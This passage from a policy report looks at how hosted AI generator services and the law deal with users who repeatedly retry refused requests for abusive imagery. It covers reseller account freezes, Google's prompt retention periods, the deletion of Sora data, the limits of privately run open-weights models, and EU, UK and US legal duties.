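Resellers can also enforce their own rules. For example, XAI Router's *Terms of Service and Content Review* allows the company to freeze the accounts of users who frequently trigger content review. The reseller may be best placed to do this because it knows which customer made each request.

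### Retention and privacy

Google stores Gemini API prompts, added context and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. The man xAI sued allegedly made requests over 72 days. Under a 55-day limit, requests from about the first 17 days would have been deleted by the end of that period.

For most Google models, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and it keeps them for up to 90 days. Logging prompts only after a detection protects the privacy of most customers, but the log may not include the milder requests that came before it. Large customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

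Keeping prompts and uploads for longer would reveal patterns that develop slowly, but it would also increase the harm from a leak, because the material can include faces, sexual interests or an unreleased film. One compromise is to delete the material after a few weeks, once any appeal is over, and keep only the date, rule and severity of each confirmed violation.

Records can also disappear when a service closes. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* reported that OpenAI would permanently delete Sora users' data after the final deadlines. Deletion is good for users' privacy, but it may also have destroyed the best evidence of how often they kept trying after a refusal.

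### Models that people run privately

None of these measures works on an open-weights model that someone runs on their own computer. The developer never receives the requests, so it has no record to check and no account to suspend. The number of attempts is limited only by the user's hardware and electricity.

Strict enforcement on hosted services could push some determined users towards open-weights models. It could still reduce misuse overall, because others would lack the equipment or skill to run these models. A company that hosts an open-weights model for other people can also keep records and suspend accounts. When people run a model privately, the main safeguards have to be built into it before its release.

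### Legal duties

The main EU, UK and US rules require companies to prevent, remove or report certain content. They don't expressly require companies that run video generators to record refused prompts and look for repeated attempts.

Two new EU bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that create or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Abreu Advogados explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added the bans to Article 5 of the AI Act and that they apply to selling, deploying or using such systems.

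The provisional deal in May applied the bans both to tools made for this purpose and to systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). ComplexDiscovery describes the final measure on intimate imagery as a conditional ban with penalties in the Act's top tier. A regulator could interpret the rule to mean that a generator lacks reasonable safety measures if it ignores dozens of attempts to undress the same person.

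Under the law's final text, an alteration doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In a series of edits, changing only the lighting in an existing clip would therefore fall outside that definition, while an earlier edit that removed someone's clothes could fall within it.

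The closest EU rule on repeated behaviour is Article 23 of the Digital Services Act of 2022. It requires online platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content. Platforms must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user provided, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. But the article applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it fits a public video feed better than a private series of refused prompts.

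In the UK, section 10 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users can encounter one another's content to take proportionate steps against illegal material. The section lists blocking users as a possible measure but doesn't specifically require services to count failed attempts to generate something.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires covered platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Tech Jack Solutions contrasts this law, which focuses on published content, with the EU's ban on the systems that generate such images. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, but expressly does not require them to monitor users or search for such material. OpenAI advises developers to make repeated misuse harder, but following this advice is voluntary, and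 the company says it is neither legal advice nor a universal standard of care.
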